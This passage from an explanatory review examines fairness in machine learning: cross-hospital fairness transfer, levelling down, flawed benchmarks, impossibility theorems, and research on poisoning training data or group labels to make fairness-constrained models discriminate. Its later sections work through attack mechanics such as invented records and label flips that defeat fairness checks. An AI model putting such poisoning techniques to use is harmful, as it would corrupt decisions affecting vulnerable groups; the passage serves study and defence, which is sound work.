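Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five outside collections, from Stanford, Bethesda (two), Alicante and Hanoi. Models that were accurate in Boston were generally accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, models that were fairer by age in Boston were also fairer elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with groups defined by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of task and trait, five had a negative correlation and three a weak positive one. In the other eight, fairness in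 Boston predicted fairness elsewhere reasonably well.

A simple sum shows how a gap can open:

new gap = old gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

An ordinary model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate there, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points.

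The researchers next asked how a developer with only Boston data should choose a model for use elsewhere. They compared selection rules in 42 combinations of outside collection, task and trait. Choosing the model whose internal features revealed least about patients' age, race or sex led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN, which trains a network to hide those traits, did best of the six training methods.

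One possible explanation is that the link between a trait, such as age, and a disease differs from one hospital to another. A network that relies on age will then make different mistakes at each hospital, while the mistakes of one that relies on signs of the disease itself will vary less. The advice to avoid relying on a trait doesn't apply when the trait truly affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

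The finding needs confirmation. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which 42 settings could not produce. They appear to come from comparing thousands of resampled averages, so they greatly overstate the certainty. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the results on race depend on one outside hospital system. Still, a hospital can't assume that a model found to be fair elsewhere will be fair for its own patients. As of 2024, according to Yang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to validate clinical models on outside data.

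### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-served group does better or because the better-served group does worse. Philosophers call the second case levelling down when it helps no one. In the loan example, the lender could reach equal opportunity by approving only 42 of group A's 60 good borrowers instead of 54. The true positive rate would then be 0.70 in both groups, but nobody in group B would benefit.

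*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains why fairness algorithms tend to level down, making results worse for the better-off group in order to equalise them. Suppose a screening program detects 90 of 100 cancers in one group and 70 of 100 in another. It could equalise the detection rates at 80% by missing ten more cancers in the first group and finding ten more in the second. It could also equalise them at 90%, but it would then have to flag many more people in the second group with healthy-looking scores, most of whom don't have cancer. A program that maximises accuracy gives a needless scan the same weight as a missed cancer, so it will usually choose the first solution.

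Some fairness algorithms narrow the gap between groups but make the network perform worse for both, so reporting only the gap can make a harmful result look like a success. When Cherepanova and colleagues trained a face-recognition network to hide people's sex, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 4.6 to 1.8 points, but accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women. Tan and colleagues tested a gap penalty on skin images grouped by age. It lowered AUC from about 0.89 to 0.86 in the better-served group and from 0.85 to 0.83 in the other.

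On tabular data, by contrast, *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that all eight methods it tested generally raised selection rates for the disadvantaged group and lowered them for the other. Depending on the method, the increase was large in 38% to 84% of tasks and the decrease was large in 31% to 63%. Some of this trade-off is unavoidable when places are limited. A recruiter with twenty interview slots can't interview more women without interviewing fewer men.

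Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) ≥ k for every group g

With k set at 0.90, the lender in the example would keep group A's threshold and lower group B's, approving six more people who default. Someone has to choose k, and where a model predicts poorly, a high minimum could cause many false alarms. But the trade-off is visible, and nobody loses a correct diagnosis just to make two numbers match. Zong and colleagues suggest a similar division, with equal performance where groups compete for something scarce, such as intensive care beds, and the best possible result for the worst-served group in diagnosis.

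The case against levelling down is very strong in medicine, because missing a cancer in one group helps no one in another. It is weaker in hiring. If biased managers supplied the labels, the ordinary model may recommend more men than merit justifies, and a rule that no group may fare worse than under that model would protect the men's advantage.

### Problems with the benchmarks

Much of the older research relies on datasets that are poor tests of fairness. Models trained on the most popular, Adult, predict whether people in a 1994 US census survey earned more than $50,000, which is not a decision any lender or employer makes. Han and colleagues found that the accuracy reported on Adult differed by up to 0.17 between papers, which they attribute to inconsistent data preparation. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of a fairness algorithm.

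COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, with a label for whether they reoffended. Cruz and Hardt refused to use it because other researchers had found that it contained biased measurements and that its inputs included information about the outcome. The label also depends on arrests, so it can make people in heavily policed areas look more dangerous than they are. Equalising a model's errors against such a label may reproduce the bias in policing.

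German Credit, the standard lending dataset, covers only 1,000 people and dates from 1973 to 1975. According to Cruz and Hardt, coding problems make it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately. This undermines one of the two software demonstrations by Mittelstadt and colleagues, which compares men and women in German Credit. The other uses the Adult dataset.

Newer data can have the opposite problem, too little bias to correct. Cruz and Hardt used five census tasks, but Han and colleagues judged three of them unsuitable for testing fairness because, when people were divided into two groups, ordinary models gave both groups nearly equal rates of positive predictions. Cruz and Hardt compared four racial groups. On the income task, their most accurate model had an equalized-odds gap of 0.38 across all four groups, but 0.16 when they included only Black and White people. A benchmark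 that divides everyone into two groups can therefore miss much of the unfairness.

Correcting for one trait can also hurt groups defined by another. In the X-ray experiments by Cherepanova and colleagues, one penalty reduced the gap between men and women for a lung condition called consolidation from 0.088 to 0.016 but increased the differences between age groups. The figures for each age group are very rough because there were only 234 test images, but few benchmarks check for this side effect.

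The bird photographs from the last-layer retraining experiments make the methods look more effective than they are on other data. Tan and colleagues found that last-layer retraining raised accuracy on the bird photographs by 4.2 points, but its effect on accuracy or AUC in the other six collections ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.3. A misleading background seems much easier to correct than differences between groups of people.

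Tuning can also change which method performs best. Tan and colleagues found that the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights), its learning rate and the choice of pre-trained model all affected fairness, so a benchmark that fixes these settings may favour the methods that suit them. But their comparison favours ordinary training, because they picked the ordinary model that came closest to the best result seen for each group, which already takes fairness into account. A hospital that picks its model by overall accuracy alone may gain more from a fairness algorithm than their results suggest.

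### When to use an algorithm and when to fix the data

A fairness algorithm is most useful when the label is sound, the model predicts well for every group, and the gap comes mainly from where the threshold falls. For tabular data, setting a separate threshold for each group is then the obvious choice if the law allows it. If it doesn't, a method that uses group data only in training may be the best available. For images, the evidence favours first tuning an ordinary network and choosing the version that performs best for the worst-off group. Adversarial training or Group DRO is worth trying after that, provided the hospital checks the results for each group among its own patients.

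Better data helps more when the model has less information about one group, as it does about group B in the loan example. Changing the threshold can't supply the missing information, but more examples from that group might, as might inputs that better predict its outcomes.

If the label is wrong, a fairness algorithm can make matters worse by equalising the wrong errors. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a health score that predicted patients' costs. Equalising the errors in those predictions would not have fixed the score, but predicting illness instead nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

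None of these benchmarks compared a fairness algorithm with spending the same money on images from new patients or on more careful labels. The case for better data therefore rests on reasoning and separate studies, and how much it would help a particular hospital or bank is still a matter of judgement. Checking the labels first is at least inexpensive, since experts could review a few hundred cases to see whether the labels are less reliable for one group than for another.

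## What has been proved about fair models

A theorem holds for every dataset that meets its assumptions, not just the ones used in a benchmark. Researchers have proved that several fairness measures conflict even when the data are perfect, and that a few false records can do disproportionate damage to a model that has to treat groups equally.

### Why the measures conflict

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend, was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, it rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races, because similar shares of the Black and White defendants who received it did reoffend, a property researchers call predictive parity. *Fair prediction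 with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both sides could be right, because a score with predictive parity must have unequal error rates when the groups' base rates, here the shares who reoffend, differ.

Her proof is a single equation. In the loan example, let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of approved applicants who repay. Then

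FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. This follows from counting approved defaulters in two ways.

Suppose the lender achieves equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. In group A, where 60 of 100 applicants would repay, it approves 54 good borrowers and 8 defaulters, so 87% of approved applicants repay. In group B, where 40 of 100 would repay, it approves 36 good borrowers and 12 defaulters, so 75% repay. To reach 87% in group B without refusing more good borrowers, the lender would have to cut that group's false positive rate to about 0.09. Defaulters in group A would then be more than twice as likely to get loans as defaulters in group B.

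In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If the program had been equally reliable for both races and had caught the same share of reoffenders in each, its false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, according to the equation.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions, which in the loan example are:

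- Scores match actual repayment rates in each group (calibration).
- People who repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who default have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. To see why, let y be the average score of people who repay and x the average score of people who default. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate, so

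group A: 0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6

group B: 0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4

Subtracting one line from the other gives 0.2(y − x) = 0.2, so y is 1 higher than x. Scores run from 0 to 1, so everyone who repays must score 1 and everyone who defaults must score 0. If the base rates were equal, the two lines would be identical, and many scores would satisfy them, including one that gives everyone the base rate.

The argument applies to any scores, whether they come from a deep network, a logistic regression or a loan officer, so no fairness algorithm can get around it. Calibration conflicts even more directly with demographic parity, because calibrated scores must have different averages in groups with different base rates.

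### Whether near-equality is enough

One reply is that exact equality is unnecessary. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) showed mathematically that, if a small margin of error is allowed, many models can have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values across groups, even when base rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real datasets that also found many models close to fair on conflicting measures.

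In the loan example, the lender could accept a false positive rate of 0.14 in group B instead of 0.20. Then 81% of approved applicants in group B would repay, compared with 87% in group A. The gaps in false positive rates and repayment would each be 0.06, and the true positive rates would still match. But the model would have to separate good borrowers from bad ones better in group B than in group A, and in the original example it separates them less well in group B.

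Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, either the model must approach perfect prediction or the groups' base rates must approach each other. This still allows gaps of a few percentage points, so it doesn't contradict Bell and colleagues. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) wrote a program that adjusts a finished model's decisions to come as close as possible to satisfying demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once. They report little loss of performance.

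Near-equality works well when base rates are fairly close and the model is accurate, but poorly for a disease that is several times as common in one group as in another. Suppose 10% of one group and 2% of another have a disease, and a test has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups. Half of the positive results in the first group are correct, but only 16% of those in the second, and no small adjustment will close that gap.

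### Choosing a measure by the harm

Chouldechova's own approach is to ask what each error does to people. Suppose defendants rated high-risk get a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average extra time that Black defendants serve compared with White defendants is

(long sentence − short sentence) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for White defendants)

Suppose, for example, that people labeled high-risk get sentences 12 months longer than people labeled low-risk, and that the false positive rate is 0.4 in one group and 0.2 in another. Among people who would not reoffend, those in the first group would then get sentences 2.4 months longer on average. Predictive parity does not prevent this gap, so unequal error rates are the more serious problem in sentencing.

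If a high score brings help, as it did in the care-management programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the people harmed are those who need help but get a low score. Chouldechova thinks demographic parity suits hiring and admissions but is hard to justify for predictions of crime.

Kleinberg and colleagues give a reason to want calibration as well. If a score of 0.7 corresponds to different risks in two groups, anyone who uses the score has an incentive to treat people differently by group. This matters most when a doctor or loan officer interprets the score. When the score triggers an automatic refusal, the error rates seem more important, provided the label is sound.

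### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much a fairness requirement reduces accuracy. On the training records, the requirement can't raise the best achievable accuracy, because it only rules models out. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) reports that Menon and Williamson quantified this trade-off.

But a model that matches the records less well may match reality better. If managers wrongly marked capable women as unsuitable, a model that must accept men and women at equal rates will disagree with some of those labels, and it may be correct. Konstantinov and Lampert cite a proof by Blum and Stangl that fairness requirements can cancel out the effects of biased data under particular assumptions about the bias. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to trust the labels. Real lenders also don't always start from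 the most accurate model, which is why lowering group B's threshold in the earlier example slightly improved accuracy.

### What ten false records can do

The discussion so far has assumed that the records are genuine, even if their labels are unfair. Theorists who study tampering often use the malicious noise model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. An attacker controls each training record with probability α and can replace the controlled records with anything. The attacker knows the learning program, the other records and the true patterns in the population, but can't choose which records to control.

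Tampering lowers accuracy even without a fairness requirement. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that an error rate of at most ε can be guaranteed only if the corrupted share of the records is below ε / (1 + ε), which is just under 4.8% for a 5% error rate. Corrupting 1% of the records therefore lowers accuracy by about 1%. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that a model can halve this loss by making some of its decisions at random.

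A fairness requirement can make an attack much more damaging if one group is small. Suppose a lender has 1,000 records, of which only 10 describe creditworthy members of a small group. The model approves nine of them, so its true positive rate for the group is 9/10. An attacker then replaces ten of the other records with invented ones, each describing a creditworthy member of this group whom the model would refuse. The measured rate falls to 9/20, or 0.45, although the model treats real people the same as before.

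In a group with 300 creditworthy members, 270 of them approved, the same ten records would lower the rate only from 0.90 to 0.87. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give a general limit on how far the measured rate can move:

change in true positive rate ≤ α / ((1 − α)r + α)

Here r is the share of all records from qualified members of the group. When α and r are both 0.01, the limit is 0.50.

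Ten unusual, invented records in a thousand have little effect on a program that only minimises its average error. But a program that must equalise true positive rates between groups has to either refuse about half the good borrowers in the other group or start approving applicants who resemble the invented ones.

### What no learning program can avoid

Konstantinov and Lampert proved that some situations defeat every learning program, however much data it has. For demographic parity, let P₀ be the smaller group's share of the population and P₁ the larger group's. They constructed a set of candidate models from which an attacker can, with probability at least one half, force a bad choice. Compared with the best candidate, the chosen model has

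extra error of at least min{α / (1 − α), 2P₀P₁}

extra parity gap of at least min{α / (2P₀P₁(1 − α)), 1}

A separate theorem covers an attack that makes the model less fair but leaves it as accurate as it could be. The table gives the minimum damage from both attacks when α is 0.01.

| Smaller group's share | Extra error | Extra parity gap | Extra parity gap with accuracy intact |
|---|---|---|---|
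| 10% | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.010 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.5% | 0.010 | 1 | 1 |

The loss of accuracy stays small throughout, but the loss of fairness grows as the smaller group shrinks. Konstantinov and Lampert worry most about the attack in the last column, because a company that monitors only accuracy would not notice it. They proved similar results for equal opportunity, where the damage depends on the share of people who both qualify and belong to the smaller group.

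The proof for demographic parity uses two imaginary populations that need opposite models. In the first, every applicant of a rare type, C, is a creditworthy member of the small group, and every applicant of another rare type, D, is a future defaulter from the large group. In the second, C and D are swapped. The learner must choose between a model that approves C and refuses D and one that does the reverse. With 1,000 records and α at 0.01, the data contain about five genuine applicants of each type, and the attacker adds about five false ones of each type, giving them the opposite group and label. Both populations then produce the same data. Whatever rule the learner uses, it will choose the wrong model at least half the time in one of the populations, and that model refuses every creditworthy member of the small group. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the number of false records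 grows too.

Konstantinov and Lampert also proved that certain learning algorithms keep the damage within a constant multiple of this minimum, but the constants are large. One of their guarantees assumes that a single candidate is best for both accuracy and fairness, and allows an extra parity gap of up to 8α / (P₀/3 + α), even with unlimited data. If the smaller group is 30% of the population (P₀ = 0.3) and 1% of records are corrupt (α = 0.01), the limit is 0.73, which is too large to be of much use. With 0.1% corrupt, it falls to a more useful 0.08.

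### Adding randomness

The learner in that proof has to pick one of two fixed models. Blum and colleagues instead let their learner follow an ordinary model most of the time but, with probability p, ignore it and approve the applicant with probability q. The values of p and q can differ between groups.

For demographic parity, this is enough to keep the accuracy loss proportional to α, as it would be without any fairness requirement. If a group has 50 of 1,000 applicants, ten false records can shift its measured approval rate by up to 17 percentage points. The learner can cancel that shift by changing decisions for about 17% of the group. That is eight or nine people, less than 1% of all applicants. In a smaller group the shift would be larger, but fewer people would be affected by the correction. Blum and colleagues prove that the total loss is at most 2α / (1 − α), or about 2% when α is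 0.01.

Equal opportunity is harder to protect, because the learner can't tell which of the people labelled as qualified really are. In the worst-case example, the attacker controls 1% of the records (α = 0.01). There are about 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, half of each group is creditworthy, and the model classifies everyone correctly. The attacker adds ten records that look exactly like group B's defaulters but are labelled "repaid". The perfect model now appears to approve only 50 of 60 good borrowers in group B, a rate of 0.83. To equalise the measured rates, the lender can either refuse 17% of the good borrowers in group A, about 75 people, or approve all 50 defaulters in group B. The second option causes fewer errors, but it still misclassifies about 5% of all applicants, five times the share of records that the attacker controlled.

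In general, the unavoidable loss for equal opportunity grows in proportion to √α. The table compares the requirements at α = 0.01, leaving out constant factors.

| Requirement | Order of the accuracy loss | At α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | α | 0.01 |
| Demographic parity | α | 0.01 |
| Calibration in each group | α | 0.01 |
| Equal opportunity | √α | 0.10 |
| Equalized odds | Constant | Does not shrink with α |
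| Predictive parity | Constant | Does not shrink with α |

Because the loss under equal opportunity grows with the square root of the corrupted share, cutting that share by a factor of 100 reduces the loss only by a factor of 10.

The attack on equalized odds works only if the small group is no larger than the share of records the attacker controls, such as 10 people in 1,000. The attacker adds a copy of each member's record with the label reversed. No model can then tell the group's good borrowers from its defaulters, so its true and false positive rates for the group must be equal. Equalized odds requires the same rates in the large group, so if half of that group would repay, the model is wrong about half of it. Predictive parity fails in the same way, since only half of the small group's approved applicants appear to repay. The result doesn't apply to a group that makes up 20% of the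 records when the attacker controls 1%.

Calibration avoids a constant loss because it applies to each group separately. The learner can recalibrate the small group's scores to fit the false records without changing the large group's scores. The proof assumes that the learner can redraw the score bands after the attack. If each band must also contain the same share of each group, the loss is constant again.

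Konstantinov and Lampert's theorems force an accuracy loss only of order α, and the large losses are in fairness, although Blum and colleagues describe this earlier work as proving a constant loss of accuracy. Konstantinov and Lampert measure fairness on the true population, whereas Blum and colleagues require the model to be fair on the tampered records and measure only its accuracy on the true population. In Blum and colleagues' framework, a lender can lose just 1% of its accuracy while the small group gets nearly random decisions, because that group hardly affects the average.

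### When only the group labels are false

An attacker may need to change only the labels that show which group each person belongs to. These labels are often wrong even without an attack, because people misreport their race or someone else guesses it, as Upstart's monitor did. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) assume an attacker who sees all the records and changes the group label on any share η of them.

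Celis and colleagues measure fairness as a ratio, as in the four-fifths rule. An ordinary fairness algorithm can reach a ratio of 0.8 on the tampered records but a far lower one on the true population, because a few changed labels can greatly change the approval rate of a group with few approvals. They therefore rule out any model that approves too few people in some group. Their guarantee depends on λ, the minimum share of the whole population that must be both in a given group and approved. If a group is 20% of the population and the best fair model approves half of it, λ is 0.1 for that group.

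With enough data, their program's error rate is within about 2η of the best fair model's. Its ratio falls short of a target τ by at most about

8ητ / (λ − 2η)

With λ at 0.1 and a target of 0.8, false labels on 0.1% of records reduce the guaranteed ratio to about 0.73. False labels on 1% reduce it to zero, so nothing is guaranteed. A refined version of the program has a tighter guarantee but needs more information about each group.

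Celis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better. If λ can be arbitrarily small, no algorithm can guarantee both accuracy and fairness, even if very few labels are false. In their experiments with linear rather than deep models on COMPAS and the Adult census data, the program made fairer decisions than the most accurate model, with a small loss of accuracy.

Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022), in *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, calculated the least tampering that makes a fairness requirement useless. The attacker wants a learner that insists on perfect equal opportunity to end up with the unfair model it would have chosen without that requirement. The share of the data to change is

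(gap × share of qualified people in the smaller group) / max(TPR, 1 − TPR)

TPR is the true positive rate for both groups together, and the gap is the largest difference between it and either group's rate. In the original loan model, the overall rate is 82 of 100 good borrowers, or 0.82. Group B's rate of 0.70 is 0.12 lower, and its 40 good borrowers are 0.20 of the 200 records. The formula gives 0.12 × 0.20 / 0.82, or about 0.03 of the records, which is about six.

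The attacker relabels six of the twelve good borrowers whom the model refused in group B as members of group A. Group A's measured approval rate for good borrowers falls from 54 of 60 to 54 of 66, and group B's rises from 28 of 40 to 28 of 34, so both are now about 0.82. If the model was the most accurate one available, it still is, because changing people's group labels doesn't affect accuracy. A learner that selects the most accurate fair model will now choose it, even though group B's good borrowers are still three times as likely as group A's to be refused.

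Jo and colleagues assume a powerful attacker who knows the learning program fully and can choose records freely. They also assume an idealised learner that finds the exact best model and doesn't use the group as an input. But the example shows how misleading a fairness check can be when the group labels come from the same source as the rest of the data.

### What the theorems leave open about deep networks

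Before *TrojFair* appeared in December 2023, Konstantinov and Lampert, Celis and colleagues, and Jo and colleagues had already published theoretical work on how well fair models resist attack. Their results do not settle the question for deep networks.

The negative results concern worst cases. A proof that no learner is always safe needs only one population and one set of models where every learner fails. A hospital's patients may differ greatly from that population, and training a deep network means choosing among far more models than the two in Konstantinov and Lampert's proof. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it can't be used to predict how much damage a typical attack would do.

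The positive results are also hard to apply, because they require enough data relative to the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a set of models can fit. Konstantinov and Lampert's guarantee includes an error term of about √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of records. For a network with millions of weights, d is typically in the millions or more. A hospital with 100,000 images would therefore get an error term larger than 1, which is too large for the guarantee to rule out any outcome.

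The theorems also describe learners that find the best model and, in some cases, satisfy the fairness requirement exactly. Developers of deep networks usually add a penalty for unfairness instead, which lets the network leave a gap between groups if closing it would reduce accuracy too much. That might weaken an attack that works by increasing the accuracy a model must give up to be fair. But a network can memorise false records if they differ even slightly from genuine ones, and the penalty would then have nothing to correct, as Cherepanova and colleagues found with clean images. Only experiments can show whether the network would treat new patients fairly.

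The attack on equalized odds does carry over to deep networks, because no model can give two identical inputs different labels. But it relies on exact copies with opposite labels, which a hospital could find by searching for duplicates. Altering the copies to avoid detection would also let the network tell them apart.

None of these theorems covers hidden triggers or changes to the inputs of a finished model, and most assume that the learner has only one dataset, of unknown quality. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that even a small set of verified records can help a great deal. A lender that checked the group and repayment history of a few hundred past borrowers could measure its model's true positive rates on them, and ten false records elsewhere in its data would not affect those measurements. The lender would need to check enough people from the small group, because rates from small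 samples are noisy even without an attacker.

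## Experiments that tamper with training data

Since 2020, researchers have measured how much damage data poisoning does in practice by adding or altering training records and testing the resulting models on clean data. Most attacked small models that had no fairness algorithm. The few who attacked fairness-trained models found that a strict fairness requirement can make poisoning more harmful, though one method resisted poisoning well when several institutions trained a model together.

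### Attacks on fairness-trained models

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, tested whether a fairness requirement makes a model easier to poison. They trained four logistic regressions on the COMPAS records to predict who would reoffend. One had no fairness requirement. Two had to keep the equalized-odds gap in the training data within a limit, one loose (0.1) and one tight (0.01), through Agarwal and colleagues' method of repeated retraining. The fourth had to equalise the error rates exactly, through Hardt and colleagues' method of correcting decisions after training.

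The attacker in these experiments knew the training data, the type of model and the fairness requirement, and could add records equal to 10% of the clean data. In the more limited version of the attack, the attacker could only choose which real people's records to add, as anyone who selects files for a dataset can, and could not change their labels.

The researchers compared an attack designed only to reduce accuracy with one tailored to models trained for fairness. The table shows the equalized-odds gap on clean test records, averaged over 100 runs.

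| Fairness requirement | No attack | Accuracy attack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.26 | Not reported |
| Loose | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Tight | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Exact | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The tailored attack raised the gap of the tightly constrained model from 0.06 to 0.37. The unconstrained model's gap was 0.21 without an attack and 0.26 under the accuracy attack, so Chang and colleagues conclude that poisoning can make a fairness-trained model more discriminatory than an ordinary one. But they don't report the unconstrained model's gap under the tailored attack. They ran the accuracy attack on all four models, and under it the tightly constrained model's gap was only slightly larger than the unconstrained model's (0.30 against 0.26), while the loosely constrained model was still the fairest. It is safer to conclude that the attack wiped out the benefit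 of a tight constraint and left some of the benefit of a loose one.

The evidence on accuracy is stronger because it comes from the same attack. The accuracy attack reduced accuracy from 94% to 88% for the ordinary model, from 94% to 78% for the tightly constrained model, and from 87% to 71% for the exactly constrained model.

### Why the requirement backfired

As in the earlier example of ten invented loan records, the attacker exploited the influence that a fairness requirement gives to small groups. Of the roughly 2,111 people in the clean training data, only about 150 (7%) belonged to the smaller racial group and had reoffended. The attacker added about 211 people, mostly from this subgroup, so the added records in it could outnumber the genuine ones.

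An ordinary model minimises its average error. The added people made up only 9% of the enlarged dataset, so the model could misclassify nearly all of them without raising that average much, and it did. A model constrained by equalized odds can't do that. The tightly constrained model classified about 20% of the added people correctly, and almost 40% when the attacker added twice as many, but as a result it made more mistakes about genuine people. It lost accuracy mostly in the larger group, whereas the ordinary model lost more in the smaller one.

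Chang and colleagues call the larger group White, but they may have swapped the two groups' names. In their data, 52% of that group reoffended, which is close to the rate other studies of COMPAS report for Black defendants. A swap wouldn't change the mechanism.

The way the researchers prepared the data probably exaggerates the effect. They first set aside the 40% of people who were hardest to classify, which raised the accuracy of logistic regression from about 67% to 94%. Those people then made up 80% of the pool from which the attacker chose records. The attacker could therefore add genuine records unlike almost any in the clean training or test data, whereas in a real dataset such people would already be in both. Adding some of them at random raised the tightly constrained model's gap to 0.13, so the attacker's careful choice still accounts for most of the increase to 0.37.

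The same kind of attack had less effect on the Adult census data. Choosing which people to add raised the tightly constrained model's gap from 0.04 to at most 0.12 and left the ordinary model's at about 0.06. Adding randomly chosen people with the wrong labels did more harm, raising the tightly constrained model's gap to 0.24 but the ordinary model's only from 0.07 to 0.08.

The sizes of the subgroups may explain this. The clean Adult data included about 400 high-earning women. The added records included roughly 420 low-earning women wrongly labelled as high earners, outnumbering the genuine ones. In COMPAS, wrong labels added only about 35 people to the smallest subgroup, which had 150, and random errors barely changed the gap. A lender or hospital with a very small subgroup therefore has reason to worry about careless labelling as well as attackers.

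### A second test with other fairness measures

Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with support vector machines, another type of simple classifier, and prepared the data in the same way. They also tested demographic parity and let the attacker change one yes-or-no detail in each added record.

Under equalized odds, an attacker who could only choose whom to add again did more damage when the fairness requirement was strict. The gap on clean COMPAS records rose from 0.082 to 0.185 when the permitted gap was 0.05, but only from 0.108 to 0.126 when it was 0.12. Changing one detail per record raised the gap to about 0.20 however strict the requirement was. This attack was also harder to notice, because it lowered the strictest model's accuracy from 95% to 90%, while only choosing whom to add lowered it to 80%.

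Demographic parity was less vulnerable. At the strictest limit, choosing whom to add changed the gap only from 0.095 to 0.099, and accuracy fell by two points. This fits Blum and colleagues' theorems, in which corrupted data reduced accuracy less under demographic parity than under equalized odds. But even on clean data, the requirement lowered the model's accuracy substantially, to 77%.

Van and colleagues also conclude that stricter demographic-parity requirements made the models less vulnerable, because the stricter models had smaller gaps after the attack. Their figures don't really support this, since the stricter models also had smaller gaps before the attack, and changing one detail per record widened the gap by 0.05 to 0.08 at every level of strictness.

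They did not attack an ordinary model, so their results can't show whether the fairness requirement made matters worse. They did rerun one of Chang and colleagues' attacks. Under exact equalized odds, the gap reached 0.16, compared with 0.25 and 0.53 for the two versions in the original study. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but its size depends heavily on the details of the experiment.

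Both studies appeared well before *TrojFair* and attacked fairness-trained models directly, but those models were simple classifiers with about a dozen inputs. Chang and colleagues' explanation could also apply to a deep network, unless the network memorised the added records.

### Attacks on ordinary models

In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Solans, Biggio and Castillo attacked models with no fairness algorithm. They poisoned logistic regressions and support vector machines, using artificial data and COMPAS. One attacker knew everything about the model, while the other had only similar data and a substitute model to practise on. Both attacks widened the gap between groups. The attacker with less knowledge was easier to catch, because accuracy became erratic and sometimes fell sharply once the false records exceeded about 20% of the data.

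Solans and colleagues also tested the false records on models other than those they were built to mislead. Records built to mislead a logistic regression strongly affected support vector machines and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, but had a limited effect on decision trees and random forests. A lender therefore can't assume that keeping its model secret will protect it, although the choice of model seems to matter. The researchers left neural networks to future work.

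*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks whose false records had to pass an anomaly filter, a program that rejects records unlike the rest. The attacks still widened the gaps between men and women in German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset on drug use. An attack designed only to reduce accuracy did so very well but had much less effect on fairness, and Solans and colleagues found the same. A company that tests its model against standard poisoning attacks could therefore miss the danger to fairness.

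Mehrabi and colleagues attacked models that had no fairness requirement and used a fairness measure only to define the attacker's goal. Van and colleagues wrongly describe this work as an attack on fairness-trained models.

Chan and Tong attacked four kinds of ordinary model, including logistic regression and decision trees, on the same three datasets. They proved that an attacker with an unlimited supply of false records can make a naive Bayes model decide by group membership alone. In their main comparison, the equalized-odds gap of a logistic regression on German Credit rose by 0.83 when the attacker added as many false records as there were genuine ones.

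Few real attackers could double a bank's dataset unnoticed, and the damage would have been obvious anyway, because accuracy fell by between 18 and 42 percentage points in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Chan and Tong describe the attack as stealthy, which is hard to reconcile with these results, though they also ran smaller attacks with smaller effects. They left fairness-trained models to future work, but they cite *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, in which Liu and colleagues (2024) poisoned models trained to remove information about people's group from the features they use. Research on poisoning therefore extends beyond ordinary models and simple classifiers.

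### Missed pneumonia in chosen groups of patients

The clearest medical experiment attacked an ordinary deep network. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used 26,684 chest X-rays labelled for signs of pneumonia. The researchers picked one group of patients at a time, by sex, age or both, and relabelled between 5% and 100% of that group's pneumonia cases as healthy before training. They did not change the images or the labels of the test set.

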